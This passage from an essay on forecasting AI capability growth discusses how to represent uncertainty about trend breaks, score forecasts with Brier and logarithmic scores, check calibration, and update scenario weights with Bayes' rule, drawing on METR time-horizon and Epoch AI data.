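Many AI forecasts put a single band around a central estimate, and that band often reflects only uncertainty in measurement, leaving out uncertainty about a change of driver. METR's wide interval for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, comes from resampling the tasks. The METR researcher who listed the measure's limitations in January 2026 had no idea whether the model's true time horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The researcher added that other reasonable conventions for timing the human testers could shift the horizons by a factor of more than 1.25.

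Whitfill and colleagues drew two lines, one with compute growth continuing and one with it slowing, and attached no probabilities to them. Their web application shows the horizon implied by any compute path a user enters, so users have to supply their own uncertainty about compute. A scenario such as AI 2027 describes one path in detail, but readers still need to know how likely that path is.

The AI Futures Model can turn a range for each parameter into a range of dates. But according to the same METR researcher, changing only the parameter for how quickly later doublings get easier can move the forecast date of the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050. METR has little data on that parameter, so the distribution of dates largely reflects the forecaster's prior beliefs about it. Still, a model of this kind can represent all three sorts of uncertainty at once if the forecaster includes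 them.

### Scoring the forecasts

For a yes-or-no question, a standard score is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but states p, the expected score is

q × (1 − p)² + (1 − q) × p²

The expected score is lowest when p equals q, because its derivative with respect to p is 2(p − q). Statisticians call such a score proper, because a forecaster gains nothing by exaggerating or hedging.

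In the worked example, the weighted forecast gives a 70 per cent chance of reaching the milestone within three years. A forecaster who averaged the growth rates, and so considered only a single arrival time of two years, might say 97 per cent. If the weights are right, the expected Brier scores are 0.21 for the weighted forecast and 0.28 for the other. The logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, penalises confident errors more heavily, so the gap is wider, with expected scores of 0.61 and 1.07.

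A forecast of a quantity needs a score for its whole distribution. The logarithmic score works here too. It is the negative natural log of the probability density that the forecast gave to the actual value, so lower is better. A forecaster who made the random-walk forecast from o3 in April 2025 would have had a central value of 11 hours for November 2026. The best models reached about 40 hours, where this forecast has a density of only 0.0075 per log unit, which gives a score of 4.9. A second forecaster who gave 70 per cent probability to the same forecast and 30 per cent to growth of 1.9 log units a year would have had a combined density of 0.25 at 40 hours, which gives a score of 1.4.

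The comparison makes the second forecaster look somewhat better than they should, because METR changed its tasks in between and the rate of 1.9 was measured later. But Kwa and colleagues had already reported a faster pace for 2024 and 2025, so a 30 per cent weight on faster growth would have been reasonable at the time.

Whether models with breaks rank above models without them can depend on how the forecasts are scored. Bauwens, Koop and colleagues (2015), in *The contribution of structural break models to forecasting macroeconomic series*, compared both kinds on 60 series for the American economy. Models with breaks came first on the error of the central forecast in 85 per cent of the quarterly series and 67 per cent of the monthly ones at the shortest horizon, though usually by less than 5 per cent. Models without breaks came first on the density given to the actual outcome in roughly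 80 per cent of the quarterly series and 95 per cent of the monthly ones. Most of these were simple models refitted to a recent window of data. No method was consistently best on either score, and the average differences were not statistically significant.

The density score is more relevant for forecasting a switch, because the forecast must give the right probability to outcomes far from the centre. The results of Bauwens and colleagues therefore suggest that an elaborate break model may describe uncertainty worse than a model fitted to a recent window of data, so a forecaster should run both.

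Forecasters can also check how often outcomes land in the tails. If forecasts are well calibrated, about one outcome in ten falls below the 5th percentile or above the 95th. Claude Fable 5.2's score in November was almost exactly at the 95th percentile of Epoch AI's interval, which is unremarkable for one release but would be a problem if it kept happening. Such checks need many separate forecasts. Sixty monthly outcomes from one starting date mostly share the same errors, so it is better to make new forecasts every quarter and score them 6 and 12 months later. Epoch AI chose six months as its main horizon because its data cover too short a period for a much longer one.

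### Evidence that should change the weights

Bayes' rule turns these scores into new weights. The odds between two forecasts are multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened. For the second forecaster above, one reading of 40 hours raises the weight on faster growth from 30 to 98 per cent. That is too confident, since other growth rates also fit the reading, but the reading clearly favours faster growth.

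An observation helps us choose between the approaches only if their forecasts for it differ. A new ECI record close to the current line fits almost all of them. If capability kept its pace for a year or two after compute growth slowed, that would count against the input model. Anthropic's AECI scores and OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2027 should help show whether each company's 2026 gains came from a catch-up phase.

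A slowdown in capability itself takes longer to detect. In the earlier example, where growth halves from 1.2 to 0.6 log units a year, the new line is only 1.5 standard deviations below the old one after a year. A model exactly on the slower line at that point is e^(1.5²/2) = 3.1 times as probable under a slowdown as under the old trend. After seeing such a model, a forecaster who had put the probability of a slowdown at 30 per cent should raise it to 57 per cent.

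### Are the weights too subjective?

The weights of 50, 30 and 20 per cent in the worked example are opinions, and a critic can fairly object that a forecast built on them only looks rigorous. The alternatives also rest on opinions. Extending a line without widening its range gives a weight of 100 per cent to no change of slope. Gott's rule, which appears to need no judgement, amounts to assuming that half of all trends that reach any given age end before they double it.

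The weights also affect some answers much more than others. Suppose two forecasters give slow growth a 10 and a 40 per cent chance, and split the rest between the other two cases in the same proportions as before. Both get a median arrival of two years, but their means are 2.2 and 3.1 years, and their chances of arrival within three years are 90 and 60 per cent. Their disagreement matters a great deal to someone planning for year three but little to someone who needs only the median.

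Evidence can also bring the two forecasters' probabilities together. If growth halves, one result on the slower trend line would raise them from 10 and 40 per cent to 25 and 67 per cent. Three models on that line, released 12, 18 and 24 months after the break, would raise both above 99 per cent, assuming the forecasters know the old trend and the scatter around it exactly. In practice, the forecasters would need longer.

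This reply is weaker for long forecasts. The reasoning trend has lasted about two years, so another break may come before forecasters agree about the last one, and a decision may be due even sooner. The weights then remain a matter of judgement. Publishing them with the result, instead of only a single band, lets a reader who thinks 30 per cent is too high try 15 and see what changes.
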